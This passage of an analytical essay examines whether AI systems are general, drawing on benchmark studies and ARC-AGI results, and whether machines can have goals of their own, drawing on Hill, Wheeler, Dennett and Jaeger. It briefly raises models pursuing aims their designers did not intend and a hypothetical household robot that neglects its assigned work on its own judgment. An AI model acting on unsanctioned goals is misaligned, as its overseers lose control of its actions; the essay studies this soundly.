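GPT-5 scored points in nine of the ten domains, so it was competent in more than one domain. But its scores were much more uneven than the adult standard. It got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. One test of this kind of memory is whether the model can recall what the user discussed with it the day before. Agents now save files and summaries, but these fill only part of the gap because they contain only what the agent wrote down.

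The total depends on how the scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that Hendrycks's team used the arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one domain offset weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero because of the missing memory. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for a similar reason, doubting that a system unable to retain anything between sessions should count as generally intelligent, however well it scores on speed.

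In August 2026 the project's website still listed totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the total of 57 is for a model from well over a year ago. The tests also leave out physical skills by design.

### Do the skills go together?

A wide spread of scores does not show whether the skills are related. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, supply evidence on this, although they set out to solve a different problem. Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, soon become too easy, and many pairs of models have never taken the same ones. Ho's team wanted to put all the models on one scale. They took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted the equation

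score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and gives 50 per cent when capability equals difficulty. The team fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so the equation predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83 and 93 per cent.

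Each model gets a single number that covers all subjects, and this number predicts most of its scores quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounts for 81 per cent of the variation on average. One number could not predict scores in both mathematics and coding if the two skills were unrelated.

The capability number used by Ho and colleagues predicts scores less well where developers have specialised. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham in which two components explain most of the variation in scores. One is roughly the capability number, and the other, which Burnham named "Claudiness", is strength at coding combined with weakness at vision and mathematics.

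This kind of correlation is weaker evidence of generality than it looks. Suppose a company sells a box of ten unrelated programs and improves all ten every year. Newer boxes will beat older ones on every test, and a single number for each box will predict its scores very well, even though no program helps any other. AI developers also improve their models on many fronts at once, which probably explains some of the correlation. The results do rule out a field in which one model leads in law, another in chemistry and another in code. The field looked much more like that in 2017, when each game needed its own network.

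### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a test of skill alone measures the wrong thing, because developers can buy skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. In simplified form:

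intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are whatever the system has before it starts learning the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations go beyond those the system has already met. Chollet's full definition measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would produce certain outputs. Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly for a real system, so the definition works better as a guide to designing tests than as a formula for scoring models.

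Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 1, and both start with 10 units of priors. If one needs 20 units of experience and the other needs 890, their intelligence scores are 0.03 and 0.001. They would get the same result on a test of skill, though the first learned thirty times as efficiently. A system that stored the right answer to every question it would ever face would have perfect skill, but its intelligence score would be zero because its generalisation difficulty would be zero.

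DeepMind's Atari networks became highly skilled but learned inefficiently. Each needed weeks of play to rival a human tester who had practised for about two hours. This comparison leaves out the tester's prior knowledge, including what they had learned from a lifetime of seeing objects move and collide.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as mirroring a shape, turns one grid in each pair into the other, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic notions such as objects and geometry, so solvers have roughly equal priors. Each puzzle gives only a few examples, which keeps experience low. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

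The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, traces how results have changed in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In a 2020 competition with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20 per cent of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best competition entry had reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, which briefly trains a network on the examples in the puzzle it is solving. Language models that answer directly still did poorly in March 2026, despite years of growth in their size and training data. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, did much better, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3.

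ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes on each task. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 37.6 per cent for the best commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and 24 per cent for the best competition entry. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 85 per cent in 2026.

The foundation suspects that training on similar puzzles explains part of this rise. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful attempts, millions of times over. The hidden puzzles would then be new to the model but similar to ones it had trained on. The foundation found a clue when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI files store colours as numbers, and the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't explain the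 code or mention ARC-AGI. This shows that the model's training included ARC-AGI data, but not how much that helped or whether anyone had trained it on the puzzles deliberately.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the objects are or what counts as winning. An AI player is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win. It has to work out the rules by experimenting, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

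The score is higher when the AI uses fewer actions. If a good human player needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI earns (h/a)² for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating the human. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human earns 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level makes up a fifteenth of the score and the last makes up a third.

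At launch, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50 per cent, and the best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10 and 0.40. These figures are not success rates, since an agent that finished only the first level of every five-level game, using four times as many actions as a human, would score about 0.4 per cent. The foundation states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but it kept each game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished, so a typical person would not necessarily solve them all. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation also designs its benchmarks to be easy for humans and hard for AI, so low early scores partly reflect how it chose the tasks.

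The failures still revealed a real weakness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reviewed 160 replays by two models that had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. Often, a model noticed what a key did but never worked out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 found within six moves that it could rotate a container and dip it in paint, but it did not combine the two actions to copy the target picture. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for known ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. In another game, Opus 4.7 won the first level while wrongly assuming that clicking teleported its character, then failed the next, where acting on that assumption no longer worked.

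These errors are consistent with Goertzel's 2023 claim that language models cannot apply what they know to very different situations. GPT-5.5 scored 85 per cent on the grid puzzles but under half a per cent on games built from the same simple ideas, as one would expect if its skill were tied to a familiar kind of task.

Part of the problem was memory. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described a test in which the company kept GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning available between turns and compressed long histories to fit in its context window. These changes tripled the model's scores, and it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first.

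ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's next generation did far better even without these aids. The foundation's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted setup also preserves hidden reasoning and compresses long histories. The November figures below are ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

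| Date in 2026 | Best result | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | No result |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Unlike some earlier aids, the adapted setup contains no advice about the games. One such aid, built by researchers at Duke University, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The adapted setup mainly helps the model retain its own work. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the setup and 35.2 per cent without it.

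GPT-6 Astra also learned the games in relatively few moves. With the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won. But the count excludes computation, and the model can do any amount of it between moves. Its best run cost about $340 per game, while the human testers received roughly $13 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each win.

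The score also doesn't account for what the model learned before it saw the games, which Chollet's definition would count as priors or experience. GPT-6 Astra's results came six months after the launch, and the public sample games would have helped any developer who wanted to generate similar ones for training. No published evidence shows that OpenAI did so. The foundation also deliberately made the 55 test games unlike the public ones, so such preparation is less useful than it was for the grid puzzles.

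If the narrowness premise means that these systems can do only the kinds of task they have practised, the results refute it, unless hidden training on similar games explains nearly all of the scores. The results do not rule out a weaker version of the premise, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, which most real situations lack. ARC Prize declines to call the result AGI for this reason.

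### Theorems, cars and robots

NDTV (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. This 1859 conjecture concerns where a particular function equals zero, which governs how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Earlier that year, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that any network in which no single link is the only connection between two parts has loops that together use every link exactly twice.

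Nobody had published a proof of either conjecture, so the models did not just recall the answers from memory. The proofs are weaker evidence of generality, because mathematics is a single domain where a computer can check much of the work during training, and deep skill there need not carry over elsewhere. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could settle an old conjecture and still do badly at ARC-AGI-3's simple games. The next model was strong in several domains. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and led on software engineering and computer use.

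After Elon Musk greeted the Riemann proof as the arrival of superintelligence, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun replied on 22 November that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence." LeCun wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while no car has reached level 5 autonomy despite billions of hours of training data, and that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without prior training.

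Level 5 means driving without human help anywhere and in any conditions that a person could handle, so LeCun's standard is much stricter than simply having driverless cars. Waymo has carried paying passengers without a driver since 2020, but only within set service areas, which is level 4. One reply that NDTV quoted similarly said that superhuman self-driving cars were already taking customers. His objection is evidence that self-driving cars lack a human's range, but not that machines cannot drive.

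Another reply was that the teenager had already had 17 years of training. Chollet's definition supports this, since a learner driver already knows how objects move and what other people are likely to do. But 17 years is only about 150,000 hours, including sleep, and even a billion hours of driving data would be more than six thousand times as much. Humans therefore still learn more efficiently, unless one also counts what evolution built into the brain, which nobody knows how to convert into hours.

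LeCun's remark about robots is harder to answer, and none of the replies NDTV quoted addressed it. In 2023 DeepMind's RoboCat still needed a hundred or more demonstrations for each new task. A robot's body causes some of the difficulty, since a weak grip or poor touch sensors would hamper any mind controlling it. But grasping an unfamiliar object also takes perception and planning. So whether this gap counts against superintelligence depends partly on whether handling objects is a cognitive domain. Hendrycks's team excluded motor skills because it considered them physical rather than mental, and a critic can reasonably reply that this removes a domain where machines do badly.

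### Is there one thing called general intelligence?

LeCun's contrast would not surprise the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they reject the common picture of a single line from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. On that definition, systems can differ in countless ways, and any formula for adding up their strengths would be arbitrary, because different weights would be just as plausible. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and sometimes combining great insight with errors that few people would make.

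On this view, neither a silly mistake nor a brilliant result shows whether a system has general intelligence. People cannot echolocate, but that does not mean they lack general intelligence. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but any link between those scores and wider ability holds for humans and may not hold for machines. The Riemann proof and the missing level-5 car are therefore both poor grounds for an overall verdict. A critic who calls a system narrow has to say which abilities it lacks and why they matter.

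Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept that one number predicts the scores on a particular set of tests, so Ho's capability scale is not a counterexample to their argument. Their argument is a bigger problem for claims that intelligence will grow exponentially, which require a single quantity to grow. Chalmers had partly anticipated this problem by restating his argument in terms of any capacity that amplifies itself. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also still works, because a system that far outperformed people in virtually every domain would rank above them under almost any weighting of the domains. The weighting matters most for systems like today's, which are ahead of people in some domains and behind in others.

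In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues argue that human intelligence is not general either. Evolution adapted people for survival in the physical world, which is why walking feels easy and chess feels hard. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, loses to ordinary computer programs. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

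Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Musk have replied that the human brain is general in a different sense, since it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. Both points can be true, since people cannot learn everything but do learn new trades and games that evolution never prepared them for. Critics say machines lack this kind of generality.

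If humans are specialised too, the narrowness premise has to rest on how many important skills humans and machines can each acquire, and how quickly, rather than on machines' failure to do everything. Goldfeder's team would make this ability to adapt the goal of AI research. They also expect specialised systems to beat general ones, because effort spent on unrelated tasks leaves less for the task at hand. Gato, which did worse at Atari than a network trained on Atari alone, fits that prediction. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are mixed. The best AI system in a preview before the launch was a small network trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 12.58 per cent according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). A general-purpose model later nearly completed the benchmark, though on a different set of games.

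In a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), the psychologist Steven Pinker called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He said people define it either circularly, as being smarter than humans in every way, or as a mystical power to solve any problem. He preferred to define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that AI will bring no singularity, "just better and better gadgets".

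Aaronson replied with an example instead of a definition. He described an AI that produces whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. With thousands of equally fast copies of other great scientists and writers, people would soon have little intellectual work left except understanding the results. Aaronson thought that nearly anyone would call this superintelligence. If so, the concept makes sense, and whether people can build it is an engineering question.

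Pinker answered that Einstein had been wrong about quantum physics and naive about world government, and that a faster Einstein would only have made the same mistakes sooner. He added that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially, and that faster thinking would not shorten experiments. Aaronson replied that the machine in the example already had Einstein's talent for finding the right theory, in addition to its speed. This answers Pinker's point about search, but not his point about experiments.

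The exchange continued in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker has long defended *g*, the statistical factor behind people's tendency to do well or badly across different IQ tests, and a reader had asked why it could not extend beyond the human range. Pinker compared *g* to a magazine's overall rating for cars. He argued that cars with better engines tend to have better sound systems too, but the rating doesn't explain how a car works, and extending it upwards wouldn't show anyone how to design a supervehicle. The same caution applies to Ho's scale. Pinker also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone could recognise but nobody will ever encounter. Aaronson took this as a concession that the idea is coherent after all, and asked why the human brain should be near the physical limit when the width of the birth canal and a limited energy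 supply had constrained its growth.

Pinker's definition does not establish the limit that Pinker drew from it, because success depends on the goal and the environment, but one mechanism can still serve many goals in many environments. In 2022 Pinker described GPT-3 as a text extrapolator that nobody used to answer email or write legal briefs, and people now use its successors for both. Aaronson listed original mathematical proofs among the things that larger models might or might not achieve by 2030, and they achieved them in 2026. If every intelligence is a collection of gadgets, then human intelligence is too, and calling a machine's abilities narrow does not establish how many gadgets one system can hold.

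## What would it take for a machine to have goals of its own?

A system could handle any task people gave it and still have no goals of its own. According to the volition premise, deep learning systems are in this position. Judging that premise requires knowing what would make a goal the machine's own. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) found no commonly accepted definition of autonomy in the cognitive sciences, and noted that engineers often use the word to mean that a machine can do some task without help. Philosophers have proposed stricter accounts, but they disagree about whether a computer could ever meet them.

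### Hill's challenge

Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, put the sceptical case in a 2022 post for Communications of the ACM. Hill argues that anyone who expects computers to develop a will should explain how wanting could arise in one. Faster technology is not an explanation, in Hill's view, since other machines, including particle accelerators such as the Large Hadron Collider, have improved enormously without starting to want things. When people say that AlphaGo wants to win, Hill holds that the only will involved belongs to the people who built it. Hill also separates two meanings of an AI "going rogue", which are turning against humanity and doing harm that its programmers did not anticipate. The second requires no will, and Hill accepts that programmed goals carry plenty of risk.

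Hill states the challenge precisely using the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of symbols, a set of internal states and a table of transitions. At each step the machine reads a symbol, and the table determines which state it enters, what it writes or which way it moves along the tape. Any program that runs on an ordinary computer could in principle run on a Turing machine.

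Such a machine can easily represent a goal. A programmer can define Wants(A, P) to mean that agent A wants the state of affairs P, and can write a program that brings P about. But then the programmer supplied the goal. Hill is looking for the source of a goal, and defines an act of volition, V, as whatever yields one. V might be in any of several places:

- V could be data on the tape, but then something must have put it there.
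- V could be one of the states or transitions, but then something must explain why the machine has that state or transition.
- V could be a random change, such as a flipped bit, but volition is deliberate and a random change is not.
- V could be an emergent property, which a whole system has although none of its parts do. Hill rejects this because observers project emergent properties onto a system from outside.
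- V could be the running of the program. Hill replies that a Turing machine defines actions without performing them, so a running process is not a Turing machine.

Hill does not present this as a proof. The post ends by asking what it is about wanting that computation fails to capture.

One can search a brain for volition in the same way. In a physical description, signals from the senses replace the symbols, patterns of neural activity replace the states, and the laws of physics replace the transition table. Suppose a woman decides to become a nurse. The search finds no volition in her. If her decision is a pattern of activity, then earlier patterns, her upbringing and her genes produced it. The laws of physics are not her decision, and a random event in a neuron is not deliberate. If emergent properties are only projections, her decision can't be one of them. A description of her brain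 defines what happens in it but doesn't make anything happen.

So the argument applies equally to people, unless brains differ from computers in some relevant way. Hill could answer that brains do something no Turing machine can do, but this would not locate V, because a brain state that no computer could reproduce would still either have a cause or occur at random. Anyone who accepts the physical description and still believes that the woman wants to be a nurse must accept that wanting can come from things that are not wants.

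A simulation of birds by the computer scientist Craig Reynolds, which the philosopher Michael Wheeler describes in *Autonomy* (2020), makes emergence harder to dismiss. Each virtual bird follows three rules, which are roughly to avoid getting too close to its neighbours, to avoid straying too far from them and to match their speed. None of the rules mentions a flock, yet the birds form one and stay together as they steer around obstacles. "Flock" is an observer's word, but the birds would move in the same way if nobody were watching. Wanting may be very different from flocking, but Hill doesn't give the argument needed to show that it is.

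The point about running programs also doesn't address the computers that people worry about, which are switched on. If volition could be a running process, a real computer might have it, even though the mathematical object that describes the computer does not.

### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Wheeler starts from control, whereas Hill starts from origins. An autonomous system governs itself, and Wheeler takes governing a machine to mean controlling it, as a governor controls the speed of a steam engine. A system can control itself without controlling everything that affects it. A footballer taking a free kick can't control the wind but can allow for it, or even use it. A system can also have more or less control. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) gives the example of a drone pilot, who needs a separate button or joystick for each independent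 way the drone can move and can't control any movement that lacks one.

Wheeler uses a 1996 analysis by Margaret Boden, a philosopher of artificial intelligence, to say which kinds of control matter. Boden identified three dimensions of the mechanisms that direct an agent's behaviour.

One is how far the agent's own history has shaped those mechanisms. If one of two identical robots learns its work in a hospital and the other in a school, they may later respond differently to the same shout, because their behaviour depends on their experience as well as their design and the present situation.

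Another aspect of autonomy is how far the agent generated its mechanisms itself, rather than having them imposed by a designer. Boden had in mind the kind of self-organisation that produces a flock, with new layers building on those below. Self-organisation is not enough for autonomy, since slime moulds and some chemical reactions also show it.

The remaining dimension is how far the agent can reflect on its mechanisms and change them selectively, like a person who notices that he interrupts people when nervous and trains himself to wait. Wheeler thought in 2020 that the best artificial models of reflection arguably still came from older AI, which used explicit, language-like rules. A language model that criticises and rewrites its own plan now does something comparable, although rewriting the plan does not change the weights that produced it.

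All three come in degrees, so Wheeler treats them as the axes of an "autonomy space". A thermostat is near zero on every axis, and a reflective adult is high on all of them. There is no single point at which a system becomes autonomous.

Wheeler thinks that full autonomy requires something more. A fully autonomous agent must be able to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience. Wheeler suggests that mechanisms might supply this too. Philosophers often describe an autonomous agent as having a set of "pro-attitudes", meaning the desires, values and beliefs that record what it approves of or prefers. Planning a life involves revising this set. Wheeler cites work by Niker, Reiner and Felsen, who argue that the brain does so by Bayesian inference, the standard rule for changing a probability when new evidence arrives:

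P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Suppose a student gives a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis (H) that law is the right career for her. She then spends a miserable summer at a law firm. This evidence (E) had a probability of 0.2 if law is right for her and 0.6 if it is not. The overall probability of such a summer was 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28, so her new probability that law is right for her is 0.16 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.57. Another summer like it would lower that to about 0.31, and she might reasonably change her plans.

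AI researchers have long used Bayesian methods, so Wheeler concludes that machines could, in principle, become fully autonomous. But the student's calculation changed only her estimate of whether law was right for her. It relied on a standard for what "right for her" means, which has to come from something other than the calculation. Wheeler also leaves open what makes a life-plan the agent's own, and whether an agent must be conscious to have one.

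### Means, ends and authority

*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Yamada, 2025) defines weak autonomy as choosing how to achieve goals that come from outside, and strong autonomy as setting and revising one's own goals and values. Strong autonomy is much the same as volitional autonomy. In Yamada's model, a system that can perceive, remember, describe its situation and move is only reactive. It becomes weakly autonomous when it can also weigh its perceptions and memories to select an action. To be strongly autonomous, it also needs a function that can rebuild all the others, including the standards it uses to evaluate its actions. Yamada judges autonomy by observable behaviour and does not require consciousness.

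Means and ends can be hard to tell apart, because a long task creates goals along the way. An agent asked to organise a conference will adopt the goal of booking a hall. A reasonable test is whether the agent drops the goal when it no longer serves anything else. If the organisers cancel the conference, the agent should stop trying to book the hall. Someone who took up the cello to please her father, and kept playing for decades after he died, has turned a means into an end.

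Hill's question also applies to Yamada's self-rebuilding function. Unless the rebuilding is random, some standard has to guide it. If a machine that values only paper clips chooses new values by calculating which would lead to the most paper clips, its original goal still determines the result. Adding a higher-level standard for choosing standards only moves the problem up a level. People face the same problem, since nobody chooses their first values. Strong autonomy can therefore mean, at most, being able to examine and change any one of one's standards in light of the others, not choosing all of them.

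*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) classifies agents by whether anyone holds a mandate over them, meaning an authorisation to act on someone's behalf which that person can revoke. An agent is delegated if it is under a mandate and autonomous otherwise, even if all its goals came from someone else. Ownership doesn't settle whether an agent is delegated, because the power to switch it off is different from the authority to direct it. By this standard, a self-driving car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, while an agent that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous.

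Ferreira's definition helps establish who is responsible for what an agent does, but it describes the agent's relation to other people, while the volition premise is about the agent's own capacities. If the owner of a delegated agent gave up all authority over it, the agent would become autonomous without any change to its weights. The game-playing agent also counts as autonomous under this definition, although it cannot question whether winning is worthwhile. Ferreira's sense of "autonomous" therefore can't show whether a system has volitional autonomy.

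### The argument from organisms

Some biologists and complexity scientists think all these accounts miss the basic requirement. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) argues that having a goal means wanting something, and that wanting requires needs. Organisms have needs because they continually make and maintain themselves, a process biologists call autopoiesis.

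In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) explains how a living cell has goals of its own. Metabolism produces proteins, fats and other large molecules, which can fold and assemble properly only in the tightly regulated chemical conditions inside the cell. The cell's membrane and transport proteins, which are also products of metabolism, maintain those conditions. Each process depends on the others, so if one fails for long enough, the cell dies. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, and a bacterium that swims towards food acts on its own behalf, even though it has no nervous system. Its basic goal, which nobody gave it, is to keep itself going.

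On this view, a computer program has nothing at stake. Jaeger grants that programs can have purposes and even select among tasks without direct human intervention, but holds that they always do so on behalf of whoever supplied the objectives and the data. Roli and colleagues argue that learning does not change this, because every learning method maximises or minimises some function that a designer chose. They also reject the suggestion that a chess program's surprising moves show a will of its own. The moves surprise people who cannot follow the calculation, but they still result from the program and the position.

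Roli and colleagues argue that a robot body would not help either. They imagine a robot whose goal is to open coconuts and whose only tool is an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. By moving around at random, the robot might discover that the block has hard, sharp corners, but it would have no reason to look for that property or to treat the discovery as progress. Even if they are right, the example is about finding the means to a goal that someone gave the robot, so it does not show that the robot could not have goals of its own. The example also looks weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has worked out the rules and objectives of unfamiliar games without instructions. Roli and colleagues could reply that programmers had already defined the world of each game and every object in it.

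Roli and colleagues also claim that the outputs of AI systems depend entirely on their inputs, and that no action comes from "the historicity of internal organization". A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *Thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objected that a language model has plenty of such history in its weights. The objection is correct as a reply to that sentence, because two networks with the same design but different training will respond differently to the same input, which is Boden's point about history. But Roli and colleagues also mean the history of something that has kept itself in existence, and a network's continued existence does not depend on anything it computes.

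Jaeger sees no reason why programs could not imitate self-making. Researchers have known since John von Neumann's work that patterns in a simple computer world can reproduce themselves, and some programs can rewrite their own rules. But Jaeger argues that any such imitation would be incomplete, and that software is separable from the hardware it runs on, while in a cell the molecules that carry the instructions and the molecules that carry them out produce one another. Roli and colleagues are open to the idea that robots made from living cells could have goals. So the objection applies to computer programs, including deep learning, but not to every artificial system. More training or larger networks would not answer it, because Jaeger thinks agency depends on how a system is organised, whatever its scale.

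Jaeger also concludes that programs cannot have general intelligence, but this depends partly on his use of Roitblat's definition, which includes setting one's own goals. A definition based only on performance and learning would not rule programs out for lacking needs.

The argument about goals plausibly explains how purposes first appeared in nature, but it does not show that self-maintenance is their only possible source. Many human purposes have little to do with staying alive. People spend decades on mathematics, and some starve themselves for a political cause. Jaeger treats self-sacrifice as an exception that usually benefits relatives or other members of the species, and suicide as a special case that takes considerable effort. But if people's goals can have so little to do with survival, or even oppose it, then having goals may not consist in maintaining oneself, even if it began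 that way.

### Dennett's survival machine

Dennett argues against the idea that a goal from a designer cannot really belong to the machine. As a functionalist, he thinks a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. He imagines someone who hibernates until 2401 to see the twenty-fifth century. The sleeper needs protection and energy for about four hundred years, so he builds a giant robot to carry his capsule. The robot has to find fuel, avoid danger and deal with rival robots, some of which might make useful allies. The sleeper can't direct it, so it must make its own plans. It may begin projects that last a century, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon the sleeper for a different cause.

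Dennett argues that if human goals can belong to people despite tracing back to natural selection, an origin in someone else's design does not by itself stop goals from belonging to a robot. Many philosophers would say that the robot's goals are only borrowed from its builder, but Dennett answers that human goals would then be borrowed too. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described organisms as survival machines for their genes, and natural selection shaped human brains because they helped those genes to spread. People can still ignore that purpose and adopt others, for example by choosing a career over having children. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being dumbfounded that philosophers dismissed this argument as too radical, since the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

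Dennett acknowledges a difference between the two cases. The robot has a designer with intentions, while natural selection has no foresight or intentions. A critic could say that human goals belong to people because they belong to nobody else, whereas the robot's goals already belong to the sleeper. But if a goal arose during training without anyone intending it, it would have no other owner, so by the critic's reasoning it could belong to the machine.

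Dennett's argument answers Jaeger's complaint that programs get their goals from outside. It doesn't refute the claim that having goals depends on self-maintenance, because Jaeger can agree that evolution produced organisms and still say that their goals arise from how they are organised now. The survival robot finds its own fuel and protects itself, but unlike an organism, it doesn't make its own parts. The disagreement is then about whether this difference matters, and for Dennett it would matter only if it changed what the robot's internal states do.

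Roli and colleagues consider the objection that no experiment could distinguish a sophisticated imitation from a true agent. They write that, if so, their argument might have no practical importance. They reply that their theory explains more than its rivals, since it accounts for self-repair as well as goal-directed behaviour. This is a reason to accept it as a theory of organisms, but a weaker reason to deny that something other than an organism could have goals.

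### A chess engine, a robot and a housekeeper

A chess engine that learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, can be compared with an imaginary household robot whose owners have told it to keep their home clean and safe. The robot learns where things belong, plans its day, recharges itself and rewrites routines that work badly, but it can't decide that cleaning is a waste of time. A human housekeeper doing the same job may leave to train as a nurse.

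| Criterion | Chess engine | Household robot | Housekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own history shaped it | Yes, during training | Yes, and it keeps learning | Yes, throughout life |
| It generated its own mechanisms | Partly, through self-play | Partly, in its routines | To a large extent |
| It can reflect on them and change them | No | Its routines, but not its purpose | Both |
| It forms and revises a life-plan | No | No | Yes |
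| Weak or strong autonomy | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Someone has authority over its goals | Not during self-play | Yes | Yes, while at work |
| It makes and maintains its own body | No | No, though it recharges | Yes |

Most of the criteria rank the housekeeper well above the two machines, and Boden's dimensions also rank the robot above the chess engine. The order is very different under the authority criterion. The engine counts as autonomous while it plays against itself, and the housekeeper at work falls into the same class as the robot. Hill's search for a source of goals does not separate the three, since it finds none in the engine, the robot or a physical description of the housekeeper.

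Now suppose the robot starts spending its evenings talking to the family's lonely grandfather and lets the laundry pile up. If it does this because it has concluded that company keeps him safe, the visits are a means to the goal it already had. The family could check by arranging for someone else to look after him and telling the robot that his safety no longer depends on its visits. If it kept visiting anyway, gave reasons for doing so and stopped only when someone gave it a better reason, it would meet most of Boden's and Wheeler's criteria for having a goal of its own. Dennett would not look for a further inner fact to make the goal real. Jaeger would still call it mimicry, because the robot has no life to lose. Researchers can observe whether the robot makes its own parts, but that would not settle whether it must do so to have goals. They can also test whether a machine will hold on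 to a goal that nobody gave it, and have begun to do so in real systems.

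## Do current systems act on goals that nobody gave them?

An AI agent asked to fix a software fault may start by installing a testing tool. Nobody asked for the tool, but it is only a means to the fix. People also speak of a model's "own goals" when training has left it with an aim its designers did not intend, when it favours the same outcomes across many situations, or when it takes up a project without having any task. The last of these would come closest to volitional autonomy, and installing the tool is furthest from it. Researchers have looked for all four in real systems.

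### Subgoals that serve an instruction

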